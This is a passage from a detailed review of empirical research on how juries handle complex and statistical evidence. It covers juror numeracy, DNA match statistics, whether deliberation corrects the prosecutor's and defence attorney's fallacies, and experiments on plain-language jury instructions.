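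The consolidation experiment of 2000 stopped at ten plaintiffs and six hours, but the largest real trial in White's data combined 328 claims, and a West Virginia trial in 2002 involved about 4,000 plaintiffs. Jurors probably find it even harder to keep so many people apart, and the identical awards to 22 and 27 plaintiffs are consistent with that. But the experiments cannot predict the size of awards in these larger trials, because awards did not follow a steady trend even in small groups. They rose with the number of plaintiffs up to four and then fell.

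Applying these results to other kinds of complexity is riskier still. A case with one plaintiff and a million pages of documents places a heavy load on the jury, but it does not require jurors to keep ten injuries apart. Heuer and Penrod's trials are better evidence about large amounts of material, though only up to the amounts that ordinary courts were handling around 1990. Very long trials may also have different jurors. Vidmar reports that jurors in federal trials of 20 days or more were slightly less likely to have a college education than those in shorter trials. None of these studies identifies a point at which juries can no longer cope.

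## Studies of numeracy, education and attitudes to science

Most of the experiments so far report what the average mock juror did, but members of a real jury may differ widely in their ability with numbers. Researchers have tested whether jurors' numeracy, education and attitudes to science predict how they use expert evidence. Many of the findings are correlations, because researchers can randomly assign the testimony a mock juror reads but not the juror's numeracy.

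### How researchers test numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers can measure it objectively with a short quiz. In one standard question, the chance of winning a car in a sweepstake is 1 in 1,000, and the test-taker must work out what percentage of tickets win a car. The answer is 0.1%. A juror needs the same conversion to see that a random match probability of "1 in 1,000" and one of "0.1%" are equally strong evidence.

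A subjective test asks people to rate themselves, with questions such as "How good are you at working with fractions?" Helm, Hans and colleagues observe in *Numeracy in the Jury Box* that courts would find this easier to use, since few people want a maths quiz as part of jury duty. But among their 345 students, self-ratings and quiz scores had a correlation of only 0.41. If both roughly follow a bell curve and a court kept the more confident half of its jury pool, about 37% of those people would be in the lower half on the quiz.

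Education and scientific knowledge are also distinct from numeracy. A person can spend many years in school and study little mathematics. Scientific knowledge includes understanding the purpose of a control group, which 60% of American adults could identify in a survey that Hans cites. Even scientific work does not guarantee numeracy. Houck (2007) gave forensic experts standard number tests in *A study of numeracy in forensic scientists*, and they did no better than people in other professions and in some ways did worse.

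Numerate jurors can also miss errors that take knowledge of the subject to spot. Helm, Hans and Reyna (2017), in *Trial by Numbers*, describe the British trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two babies. A paediatrician squared the chance of one sudden infant death, roughly 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. A numerate juror could have checked the multiplication and found nothing wrong, but the calculation wrongly assumed that the deaths were independent. A genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely in a family that has already had one. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction because the defence had not received evidence that one child had died naturally.

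### Error rates, anecdotes and match statistics

In an earlier study by Scurich and John, participants barely responded to a laboratory's error rate. In a 2015 experiment, Scurich tested whether poor numeracy or a lack of vivid detail could explain this. The 568 participants read about a rape trial in which the laboratory's error rate was either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Some also read anecdotes that made the technician seem sloppy, biased or both.

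The error rate affected only the verdicts of numerate participants, and the anecdotes affected only those of less numerate participants. This may explain why some earlier experiments found so little response to error rates, because an average over both groups would hide the numerate participants' response.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. Scurich divided the participants into two groups by their scores, although most had scored near the top of the scale. He reported a p-value below 0.05 for a second analysis, which used the full range of scores, but the printed test statistic (7.43 with three degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. It is also unclear whether the numerate jurors reasoned better. An error rate describes a laboratory's work in general, and a sloppy technician is a good reason to think that this particular test was more likely than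 most to be wrong.

Numerate people seem better at ranking match statistics. In *Using mixture models to examine group difference among jurors* (2021), Kaplan-Damary, Thompson and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in which online participants chose the stronger of two forensic statements. Their results for the first experiment, which had 120 participants, imply that people with higher self-rated numeracy would correctly pick "one person in 100,000" over "one person in 1,000" about 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the rest.

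Other results are mixed. Kaplan-Damary and colleagues note that confidence in maths predicted responses in experiments by Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, but numeracy did not consistently predict responses in those by Martire and colleagues or by Thompson and Newman.

When numeracy does matter, its effect can be small. In one mock trial, 430 jurors heard about mitochondrial DNA, which is weaker evidence of identity than ordinary DNA because people share it with their mother's relatives. Numeracy, scientific reasoning and a liking for effortful thought each predicted how well jurors understood the evidence, but each accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

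### The gist of a number

Some errors persist among numerate people. *Trial by Numbers* gives the example of a disease that 10% of people have and a test that is right 80% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. When asked whether the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is closer to 30% or 70%, most people choose 70%, including medical experts. The correct figure is 31%, because out of 100 people, 8 of the 10 who are sick and 18 of the 90 who are healthy will test positive, so 8 of the 26 people who test positive are sick.

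Helm and colleagues argue that people who get this wrong usually have the necessary knowledge but lose track of which group a number refers to. They confuse the 80% chance that a sick person will test positive with the 31% chance that a person who tests positive is sick. The prosecutor's fallacy has the same structure. People also tend to judge a 10 in 100 chance as higher than a 1 in 10 chance, even though they know the two are equal.

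The explanation comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact wording or figure and its gist, meaning what it amounts to in context. For someone planning a bungee jump, a 10% chance of rain is low but a 10% chance of death is very high. Adults rely mostly on gist when they make decisions. The theory therefore predicts that jurors will use a match statistic better if an expert explains whether it is high or low for that kind of evidence, or sets out the groups in a simple table, than if the court merely selects jurors who are good at arithmetic.

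Reliance on gist may also explain why mock jurors in several experiments treated very different likelihood ratios alike, since 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 billion can both become "very rare". But if a million other people could have left the sample, a profile with an RMP of 1 in 1,000 will match about 1,000 of them, while one with an RMP of 1 in 1 billion will almost certainly match none. Jurors need the exact figure to work out what it means in such a case.

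The advice has not always worked, either. In the experiment with 430 jurors, some received visual aids and examples that conveyed the gist of the DNA statistics, but they understood the evidence no better than the others.

### Numeracy and damages

Hans and Reyna propose that jurors deciding damages first ask whether the plaintiff deserves anything, then whether the award should be low, medium or high, and finally what sum fits. If so, jurors should agree more about how serious a case is than about how much money to award. *Trial by Numbers* describes an experiment in which people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was but proposed very different punitive awards.

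The 345 students tested the last step. Each read about a car accident that had caused either two years of pain or lifelong pain. Before choosing an award, some had to say whether it should be above or below $1.5 million. The researchers described this sum to some students as the median lifetime income and to others as the cost of renovating a courtroom. These are the typical awards, converted from averages of their logarithms so that a few huge sums do not dominate:

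| | Two years of pain | Lifelong pain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numeracy | $51,000 | $50,000 |
| Higher numeracy | $55,000 | $204,000 |
| No figure mentioned | $29,000 | $17,000 |
| $1.5 million as courtroom costs | $112,000 | $214,000 |
| $1.5 million as lifetime income | $46,000 | $282,000 |

Only the numerate students and those who read about lifetime income gave reliably more for lifelong pain. Both effects were modest. The interaction of injury length with numeracy explained about 2% of the remaining variation in awards, and its interaction with the type of figure explained about 4%. The pattern did not appear with self-rated numeracy.

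The lifetime income result is more useful because Helm and colleagues assigned the figures at random, so they can say that the description caused the difference. Numerate students may have differed from the others in many ways besides numeracy. Numeracy was also not enough by itself, since even numerate students did not award more for lifelong pain when they had no figure to compare it with.

### Attitudes to science

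In a mock trial that Hans and Kaye ran with community members, people with more reservations about science understood the mitochondrial DNA evidence less well, as did those who feared the sample was contaminated and those with less education. Belief in the promise of science made no difference, although Hans had expected people with a favourable view of science to try harder and understand more.

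Jurors who distrust science may pay less attention to scientific evidence. But confusion about science may also lead to distrust, and poor teaching could cause both.

A juror who understands the evidence can still be biased. In motivated reasoning, people unintentionally judge evidence in favour of the conclusion they want. Hans describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not. Each side was more convinced by the study it agreed with, and their views ended up further apart. Some of this could be reasonable, since a result that contradicts well-founded beliefs deserves extra scrutiny, but becoming more certain after reading mixed evidence is harder to defend.

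Numeracy may make this worse. In a study of climate change by Dan Kahan and colleagues, the people with the most scientific and numerical skill were also the most divided along cultural lines about how dangerous it is. Helm and Dunlea (2016), in *Motivated Cognition and Juror Interpretation of Scientific Evidence*, looked for the same pattern in a criminal case with mitochondrial DNA. They expected conservatives to lean towards conviction and liberals towards acquittal, and more educated people to be better at finding support for either view. Among their 91 online participants, education had these correlations:

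| Correlation of education with | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the defendant guilty | −0.37 | 0.33 |
| Credibility of the prosecution's expert | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| Strength of the prosecution's case | −0.53 | 0.38 |

The conservative group had only about 25 people, and its correlation with verdicts could be due to chance. But the difference between the liberal and conservative correlations is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.006).

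It is much less clear that reasoning ability caused the gap. Helm and Dunlea used years of education as a stand-in for scientific literacy and did not test numeracy. Educated liberals may be more liberal than other liberals, or have read more about wrongful convictions, and educated conservatives may be more conservative than other conservatives. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the strength of people's views and test their numeracy. They could also vary which side the science favours. If numerate jurors are rationalising, they should criticise a method when it hurts the side they prefer and accept the same method when it helps.

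### Groups that averages hide

A review of 206 studies found that few, if any, personal characteristics usefully predicted verdicts. Researchers usually choose the groups to compare in advance, such as men and women, so they can miss other differences between jurors. Kaplan-Damary and colleagues instead looked for groups based on participants' answers.

They began with a model that gives each forensic statement a score for perceived strength. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often people should choose the statement with the higher one:

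chance of choosing A over B = e^(a − b) ÷ [1 + e^(a − b)]

Here a and b are the two scores. The ordinary version gives everyone the same scores. A mixture model allows two groups with different scores, finds the scores that best fit people's choices, and estimates the size of each group. In all three experiments, the model with two groups fitted the choices better than the model with one.

In two of the experiments, the groups disagreed about flat statements such as "matches the fingerprint of the suspect" or "suspect was the source". The scores imply how often each group would choose such a statement as stronger than an RMP of 1 in 10 million:

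| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (121 people) | 90% | 7% | 56% |
| DNA (138 people) | 75% | 2% | 43% |

The larger groups made up 59% and 56% of participants. Most participants had a strong preference, though the last column alone gives the opposite impression. Numeracy, education, age, gender and knowledge of forensic science did not predict who preferred the numbers.

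In the remaining experiment, a quarter of the 120 participants hardly distinguished between any of the statements. Their scores imply that they would choose "one person in 100,000" over "one person in 10" only 59% of the time. People who rated their numeracy higher, older people and better educated people were less likely to be in this group. Some of the group may have been clicking at random, which real jurors have less reason to do. The samples were too small to show whether there were more than two groups.

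Kaplan-Damary and colleagues suggest that experts present their findings in several ways so that more jurors understand them. This is sensible when the expert is wording the same statistic differently. But a random match probability does not justify saying that the suspect was the source, so an expert who adds that statement to help more jurors understand overstates the evidence.

If courts drew jurors at random from people like the 121 participants in the fingerprint experiment, 95% of six-person juries and nearly all twelve-person juries would include both people who find the flat statement stronger and people who find the number stronger. Small juries would also differ more from one another. If a quarter of jurors could not tell strong statements from weak ones, they would form a majority on about 4% of six-person juries and 1% of twelve-person juries.

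## Whether deliberation corrects misunderstandings

When only some jurors understand a statistic, discussion could spread either the right answer or the wrong one. For the right answer to spread, at least one juror has to know it, say it, and show the others that it is right.

If 30% of people know something and the court picks jurors at random, a jury of eight has a 94% chance of including at least one person who knows it, but convincing the other jurors is harder. A juror who remembers that an expert compared about 600 points on the DNA can show the others her notes or the expert's slide, but one who understands that a match is still evidence even when other people match can only argue her case, and jurors who disagree can argue back. If nobody can settle the question, jurors may side with the majority, which helps only if the majority was right to begin with.

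### Two hairs in a sweatshirt

The Delaware mock trial, which had 480 mock jurors in 60 juries of eight, is the fullest test of whether deliberation corrects misunderstandings. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004, *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*) adapted the case from *State v. Pappas*, a Connecticut bank robbery. In their film, a masked man robs a bank and runs, and the police find a blue sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood. An anonymous caller names Kevin Jones, who owns a similar sweatshirt, has a scar like the one a teller noticed, and has been seen with a large roll of cash.

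In the mock trial used in *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007), the mitochondrial DNA of the defendant, Jones, matches the hairs in evidence. A cell has one nucleus but hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, so laboratories can often get mitochondrial DNA from a few hairs that contain too little nuclear DNA. The researchers chose this type of evidence partly because it was new to most jurors. They based the trial on a real case in which the jury convicted the defendant, Pappas, without hearing a defence expert. They added a defence expert and made the other evidence more ambiguous so that the mock jurors would have to deal with the DNA.

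The two experts in the film agree that the samples match but disagree about how many other men could have left the hairs. The FBI's analyst has a database of 5,071 white people, none of whom has this profile. He adds Jones to the count and puts the profile's frequency at 1 in 5,072. About 29,000 white men live in the area, so he accepts that about 6 of them would match.

The defence expert says that about 57 local men could not be excluded as the source of the hairs. Some people have two versions of their mitochondrial DNA that differ at a single point, a condition called heteroplasmy. A hair might show one version while the sample that the police take from the same man shows the other, so the FBI does not exclude anyone over a single difference. Nine people in the database were one difference away from the hairs. With Jones, that makes 10 in 5,072, or about 57 local men.

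Which figure a juror accepts can matter a great deal, depending on the other evidence. Suppose that any of the 29,000 men could have left the hairs, and that the scar, the build and the rest of the evidence fit only some of them. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that Jones is the source:

| Other men whom the rest of the evidence fits | If 1 in 5,072 match | If 10 in 5,072 match |
|---|---|---|
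| All of them | 15% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 95% |

Neither figure is quite right. The defence expert's 57 is the number of men whom the test cannot rule out, but most of them are much less likely sources than a man who matches exactly. A man whose sample differs from the hairs in one place could have left them only if he has both versions and the hairs showed the other one, which the expert herself called a small chance. The analyst's 6 could be too low. Even if the database of 5,071 people were a random sample, which it was not, a profile missing from it could still be as common as 1 in 1,700, at 95% confidence, and about 17 local men would then have it.

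### Scores before and after deliberation

The mock jurors answered the same questions after the film and again after deliberating. Most of the questions were statements to mark true or false:

| Statement or question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts compare about 600 base pairs (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
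| Heteroplasmy means having mitochondrial DNA that differs at certain points (true) | 68% | 69% |
| Which identifies people better, nuclear or mitochondrial DNA? (nuclear) | 89% | 89% |
| The evidence excludes at least 99% of the population (true) | 69% | 69% |
| The evidence is completely irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| The sequence of base pairs is important (true) | 84% | 83% |
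| Mitochondria are inside the nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
| The evidence shows about a 1% chance that someone else did it (false) | 43% | 32% |

Dann and colleagues combined eight of these questions into a comprehension score, leaving out the statements about 99% and 1%. The average rose from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8 after deliberation, a small but statistically significant gain. When the researchers included the other two statements, deliberation no longer made a significant difference.

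The small gain may not all come from discussion. Every mock juror deliberated, so the study couldn't measure how much people improve simply by answering the same questions twice. Still, 77% of the jurors said deliberation had helped them understand the expert evidence.

Education mattered more than deliberation. Jurors with more schooling scored higher before and after deliberating. Those who had taken more science and mathematics courses also did better than equally educated jurors who had taken fewer.

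### Why the right answer did not spread

Nearly every jury probably had someone who answered each question correctly. Even for the hardest statement, which 43% of jurors got right, a random group of eight has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Some of these jurors were no doubt guessing, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. But if one correct juror were usually enough to correct the others, scores after deliberation should have been far higher.

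A simple majority rule fits some of the results well. If every juror adopted the view that most of the jury held at the start, and ties went each way equally often, the share of correct answers about the 600 base pairs would rise from 58% to 67%. It actually rose to 68%. The share for the 1% statement would fall from 43% to 35%, and it fell to 32%. But the same rule predicts that correct answers about where mitochondria are would rise from 70% to 87%, and they fell slightly. Jurors may never have discussed that question, since they didn't need the answer to decide who robbed the bank.

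Juries also did little to find out which members knew most. Dann and colleagues watched recordings of all 60 deliberations and found that the foreperson was often whoever sat at the head of the table or spoke first. Men led 63% of the juries, although they made up 48% of the jurors. Forepersons had taken more science and mathematics courses on average, but many did little to keep order or to bring in quiet members, who might have had the right answer.

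*Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, an Australian report, calls deliberation "inadequate" as a remedy for misunderstood DNA evidence. It cites two earlier Australian studies, one of which interviewed jurors from six criminal trials in New South Wales. Jurors who admitted that they had found the DNA evidence difficult still convicted. These interviews give reason to doubt that deliberation reliably clears up confusion, but they cannot show how much the jurors understood before deliberating, or whether they convicted because of the DNA or other evidence.

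### What happened to the two fallacies

The defence lawyer in the film argued that the match was worthless because dozens of other men could have left the hairs. This is the defence attorney's fallacy, and before deliberation 40% of the mock jurors agreed that the DNA evidence was "completely irrelevant" for this reason. That is more than twice the highest rate that Kaye and colleagues cite from earlier studies. Deliberation did not correct the error, as 51% rejected the statement both before and after.

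The questionnaire may exaggerate how much this fallacy influenced verdicts. Kaye and colleagues report that few jurors argued during deliberation that the match was irrelevant. Jurors more often said that the other possible sources left a reasonable doubt, which a juror can believe while giving the match some weight. In one jury, someone responded by combining the match with the other evidence about the robber, as Bayes' rule requires: "But that is not 57 males of six foot tall, 170 pounds".

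Jurors who committed the prosecutor's fallacy are harder to count. Before deliberation, 48% of the jurors agreed that the DNA showed about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime, although neither the prosecutor nor his expert had said so. But a juror who started at even odds could have arrived at 1% by Bayes' rule, as with the 98% answers in the ski-mask case.

Kaye and colleagues estimated how many jurors had made the error by comparing two groups. Of the 330 jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of people, 180 (55%) also accepted the 1% statement. Of the 109 who did not accept the 99% figure, 42 (39%) accepted the 1% statement, presumably for some other reason. If 39% of the first group also accepted it for some other reason, that leaves 16% of that group (55% − 39%) who mistakenly inferred it from the 99% figure.

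The researchers call 16% a very rough estimate. It is too low if many of the 109 were confused and answered at random, because 39% is then too high a rate to subtract. If they instead rejected the 99% figure because they distrusted the DNA, they should have been less inclined than the others to accept the 1% statement, and the estimate is too high.

After deliberation, the share of jurors who rejected the 1% statement fell from 43% to 32%, while the share who said they didn't know stayed at 8%. Deliberation may therefore have spread the prosecutor's fallacy. Another explanation is that jurors had become surer that Jones was guilty, and someone who is 99% sure may agree with the statement without thinking hard about what the DNA alone can show. But before deliberation, jurors who favoured conviction were no more likely to accept the statement than those who favoured acquittal (46% and 47%).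 This makes the second explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

In this trial, deliberation taught jurors a few facts about the test, but it did not correct the belief that the match was worthless, and it probably made jurors somewhat more likely to misread the 1%. Most of the facts they learned were ones a juror could remember or look up. The two fallacies are errors of reasoning, and jurors had nothing to look up that would reveal them.

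### More certain but not necessarily more accurate

Jurors also estimated how likely it was that Jones was the robber. The median rose from 80% before deliberation to 90% afterwards, and the average rose from 69% to 75%. The change came from jurors who had not at first favoured conviction:

| Preferred verdict before deliberation | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 90% | 90% |
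| Unsure | 64% | 84% |
| Not guilty | 42% | 59% |

These jurors had become more certain, but nobody can say whether they had become more accurate. Jones is fictional, and the correct probability depends on how strong the other evidence is and which expert's figure a juror accepts. If that evidence fits 1 in 100 of the other men, the correct probability is 64% with the figure of 57 and 95% with the figure of 6. A juror who moves from 80% to 90% is therefore getting further from the correct probability if the first figure is right, and closer if the second is.

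Hearing other jurors agree can also raise a juror's confidence more than it should. All eight jurors have seen the same film and heard the same two experts. If seven say that Jones is guilty, the eighth has learned how the others read the evidence, which is worth something, but does not have seven new pieces of evidence.

Some of the increase may reflect better reasoning. In 36 of the 60 juries, at least one person explicitly combined the DNA with the other evidence, as the juror who mentioned the robber's height and weight did. Sixteen of those 36 convicted, compared with 4 of the 24 in which nobody made such an argument. Dann and colleagues caution that the cause is unclear. Jurors who already favour conviction have more reason to make this argument, and juries that were evenly split at first may have produced more arguments of every kind.

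The increase in certainty did not lead to more convictions. Before deliberation, 48% of the jurors favoured a guilty verdict, and afterwards 50% did. Twenty juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree. Jurors seem to have demanded more proof after deliberating. Kaye and colleagues estimated that the probability of guilt at which a juror was equally likely to vote either way rose from 68% to 76%. The later estimate is very imprecise, with anything from 59% to 96% compatible with the data.

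Among the 216 jurors who favoured acquittal after deliberation, 54 had put the probability of guilt at 90% or more. Kaye and colleagues suspect that some of them misread the question and gave the probability of innocence. Others may have meant their answer. One juror said everyone could see that Jones had done it but still wanted something "a little more iron clad".

### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

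The researchers also tested whether four aids would help. They assigned ten juries to each of six versions of the trial. One version had no aids, one allowed only notes, and one allowed all four aids. The other three each allowed notes and one other aid, which was either written questions to an expert, a checklist about the DNA, or a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary.

Before deliberation, the aids made no significant difference to comprehension. Afterwards, jurors with notebooks scored higher than jurors without them on both the eight-question and ten-question scales (p = 0.04 for each). Checklists significantly improved scores only on the ten-question scale (p = 0.03). Taking notes alone and asking questions did not measurably improve scores.

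The evidence for the notebooks and checklists is fairly weak. The researchers ran many comparisons, and they found no significant differences when they compared each version separately with the juries that had no aids. Jurors who had notebooks as well as notes, and those who had all four aids, did outscore those who could only take notes.

Notebooks may have helped only once jurors could talk because a juror could then use a slide to show the others that a fact was right. The recordings give this explanation only modest support. Jurors mentioned the notebooks' contents aloud 17 times, in 11 of the 20 juries that had them, mostly to point to the slides. Jurors used the checklist together even less. Two of the 20 juries that had it tried to work through its seven questions as a group, and both gave up about halfway.

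Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so, although their questions were often good. They asked the experts 49 questions, ten of which were about the FBI's database, whose weaknesses affect both figures, the 6 and the 57.

### Errors that jurors pass on

Jurors forget a great deal, so they should benefit from combining what they remember. *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (Thorley, Beaton and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which mock jurors recalled on average only six of the 16 most important pieces of evidence in a murder trial. If eight such jurors each remembered six pieces at random, together they would remember nearly all 16. Real jurors will do less well because they tend to remember the same striking facts and may not mention everything they know.

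Jurors also remember things that never happened. In another experiment that Thorley and colleagues describe, four plaintiffs sued a chemical company over polluted water, and some mock jurors recalled that all four had developed cancer when only one had. A juror who repeats such a mistake during deliberation may pass it on to the others.

Thorley and colleagues tested whether this happens. They showed 124 students 30 minutes of film from a real murder trial, in which the prosecution said that a man had shot his wife and the defence said that she had shot herself. Half the students could take notes. All of them then read what they believed was part of a real jury's deliberation, with 24 statements about the evidence and the lawyers' arguments. In some students' transcripts, the researchers had added six false statements that favoured the prosecution, such as a juror's claim that a witness had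 described the husband's bad temper. Nobody in the transcript challenged them.

The students gave a verdict and then said where they had come across various pieces of information. Those who had read the false statements attributed 31% of them to the trial, while the other students attributed 13%. The difference is about one false memory per person. Both groups were equally good at recognising what had been in the trial, so the false statements had not damaged their memory in general.

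Students who had taken notes and could still look at them attributed 31% of the false statements to the trial, the same as students without notes. Thorley and colleagues suggest that when a statement was missing from their notes, the students may have assumed they had failed to write it down.

The evidence that the false memories changed any verdicts is weaker. Among students who had read the false statements, those who attributed more of them to the trial were more likely to convict. But the conviction rate was about 42% both for students who had read the statements and for those who had not. If the false memories had strongly influenced verdicts, the students who had read the statements should have convicted more often. The students also gave their verdicts before the memory test, so some who had already decided the husband was guilty may have been more inclined to believe they had heard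 incriminating evidence.

A live jury could do better, because someone can object to a false claim. Thorley and colleagues cite several studies in which jurors rarely corrected one another, but their own experiment could not test whether jurors would do so. A future study could test this by planting an actor in a live mock jury to make the false statements and letting the real participants challenge them.

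In the Delaware recordings, one juror said that, for all the jury knew, the FBI had taken its samples only from Latin Americans in San Francisco, although the FBI's analyst had testified that they came from white people across the country. The juror's broader worry, that the database might not represent the local population, was still sound. Jurors were much more accurate when they relied on their notes. Dann and colleagues counted 142 times that jurors referred aloud to their notes and found only one mistake, in a witness's surname.

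## Experiments on plain-language instructions and tutorials

Jurors often fail to correct one another's mistakes, so courts may do better to explain things more clearly before deliberation. Jurors need instructions from the judge on the law, such as what the prosecution has to prove, and explanations of the science from experts. A juror can understand the law but not the science, or the science but not the law, and researchers have mostly tested clearer instructions and clearer expert explanations in separate experiments.

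### What makes an instruction hard to follow

Randall (2019) quotes an old Californian instruction about memory: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In 2003 California replaced it with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember", according to *Tackling Legalese* (2014).

The old version is hard to follow, even though it is only ten words long. It turns verbs such as "forget" into nouns (nominalisation), so it leaves out the people who forget. It also contains a double negative, "not uncommon", which a listener has to work out while the judge reads on.

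Passives and embedded clauses also make instructions harder to understand. Severance and Loftus (1982), in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, quote another instruction that told jurors never to "speculate to be true any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness". The passives "suggested" and "asked" place one clause inside another. A plainer version might be "If a lawyer's question hints at something, don't assume that it is true." They also give a worse example from Washington State, a definition of "knowledge" with five "or"s. Without the "or"s, the court would need 24 separate versions to cover every situation.

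Many American judges read from pattern instructions, standard texts that committees write to be legally accurate. Appeal courts may overturn a verdict if an instruction misstates the law, but they are reluctant to overturn one on the ground that jurors misunderstood the instruction. Steele and Thornburg (1988), in *Jury Instructions*, describe a Missouri case in which the jury asked whether a party had to prove all the elements of a claim or only some. The judge pointed out that the word "and" connected them. Everyone agreed that this was correct, but the appeal court held that the judge should not have added anything to the pattern instruction.

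### Gains from rewriting

In 1979 Robert and Veda Charrow published an experiment on 14 civil jury instructions from California. They played the instructions to 35 people called for jury service in Maryland, who explained each one in their own words. The Charrows identified the constructions that caused confusion, removed them and tested the new versions on 48 other people. Overall comprehension was 35% higher than with the originals. Comprehension improved even for instructions about difficult concepts, which is evidence against lawyers' common argument that the law is hard to follow however it is worded.

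Amiram Elwork, Bruce Sales and James Alfini reported larger tests in *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982). They recruited 314 paid volunteers from voter lists in Lincoln, Nebraska, showed them a film of a judge reading instructions, and asked them short questions about the law. In another test, 18 mock juries watched a filmed trial and deliberated, and the researchers then questioned two or three jurors from each.

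Steele and Thornburg, lawyers without training in linguistics, rewrote five Texas jury instructions. Sixty people waiting for jury service in Dallas heard each instruction once, some in the old version and some in the new, and then explained what they thought the judge meant.

| Test | Pattern instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder, short questions | 51% correct | 66% after one rewrite, 80% after a second |
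| Burglary, short questions | 65% correct | 80% correct |
| Members of mock juries, after deliberation | 40% correct | 78% correct |
| Dallas, share of the legal points that people explained correctly | 13% | 24% |

The Dallas scores are much lower mainly because the test was harder. People had no case to relate the instructions to, and they got no credit for anything they left out. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* quotes a research article that puts mock jurors' understanding of standard instructions at 50% to 70%, depending partly on the type of test.

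With the old Dallas instructions, people left out 86% of the legal points and got only 1.5% wrong. Steele and Thornburg take the omissions as failures to understand, but some people must have understood a point and then forgotten it, or not thought it worth mentioning. The improvement with the new version is more informative than the scores, because both versions were tested the same way. It was largest for an instruction on "new and independent cause" (6% to 30%) and smallest for the presumption of innocence (17% to 23%).

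Jurors may learn almost nothing from some pattern instructions. Severance and Loftus showed college students a filmed trial and then asked about the law. Students who heard no instructions got 36% of the questions wrong, and those who heard both general and specific instructions got 30% wrong. The specific instruction on criminal intent did not reliably change how well students understood intent.

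Severance and Loftus then rewrote the instructions, and the new versions improved understanding compared with both the old ones and no instructions. The rewrite also added information. In the earlier test, 29% of the students doubted that anyone could ever prove a person's intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the new instruction stated that this is possible. Some of the gain may therefore come from the added information. Courts could still use the new version, since jurors need to know this, but an editor who only removes passives and double negatives might achieve less.

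Jury instructions can be written in plain language and still be legally accurate. *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (Severance, Greene and Loftus, 1984), a follow-up study, reports that judges rated its revised instructions positively. Many lawyers have still resisted plainer wording. Randall writes that some regard the instructions as "sacred texts" that should inspire awe, while others doubt that jurors would listen to clearer ones.

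### Written copies

Jurors who forget an instruction can look it up if they have a written copy. Steele and Thornburg describe an experiment from the early 1970s in which mock juries with a written copy spent 14% of their deliberations applying the instructions, compared with 6% for juries that had only heard them. They also estimate, from a survey of 133 real juries in Texas, that 61% reread all the instructions aloud and that jurors in 37% openly disagreed about what the instructions meant.

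Jurors can still misunderstand an instruction when they have a written copy. Jurors in Washington State take the instructions into the jury room, so Severance and Loftus expected jurors' questions to the judge to reveal misunderstanding more than forgetting. Over one year, 99 of 405 juries sent at least one question. Some questions were about the evidence, but many were about the law. One jury wrote that it was split 11 to 1 because a juror needed a better definition of intent, and the judge replied, "Please read the instructions again."

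Jurors cannot always explain the instructions to one another. Steele and Thornburg cite a mock jury whose members made seven wrong statements about the judge's instructions; the other jurors corrected only one of them. A written copy helps when jurors forget the instructions, but they also need wording they can understand.

### Applying the law

A juror who can explain an instruction may still be unable to apply it to a case. Elwork, Sales and Alfini tested this in 1977 with instructions on negligence, and later researchers disagree about the result. Severance and Loftus found no evidence in the study that rewriting the instructions helped people apply the law. Steele and Thornburg report that people given the original instructions made significantly more mistakes in applying the law, especially when the plaintiff had also been careless.

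In Severance and Loftus's experiment, students applied the law correctly 58% of the time without instructions and only 60% of the time with the full set of old instructions. The 1984 follow-up concluded that rewording the instructions can help jurors both understand and apply the law.

Elwork and colleagues also found that mock juries given rewritten instructions reached significantly different verdicts from juries given the old ones, although both had watched the same trial. The difference alone does not show that the new instructions led to better verdicts, but jurors who received them understood the law much better, so it is reasonable to trust their verdicts more.

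### Judges' directions about DNA

A judge can also try to explain the science. In 2003 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that judges develop a model direction (instruction) to help juries evaluate DNA evidence and its statistics. Dartnall and Goodman-Delahunty tested the Commission's proposed text in a 2006 jury simulation and found it ineffective.

*Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence* (Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson, 2010) reports that a direction advising caution had a negligible effect on how guilty mock jurors thought the defendant was. Jurors who were already cautious would have had no reason to change their view, so this result alone does not show that jurors learned nothing. However, the mock jurors also made logical errors about what the DNA testimony meant. A general warning is unlikely to correct such errors unless it also explains how to reason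 correctly.

### An 18-minute tutorial

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson tried having the expert teach jurors instead. With advice from lawyers and scientists, they wrote an 18-minute tutorial that explained the structure of DNA, then how a laboratory produces a profile, and finally what a random-match probability (RMP) means. Each step built on the earlier ones so that jurors would not face the hardest ideas first.

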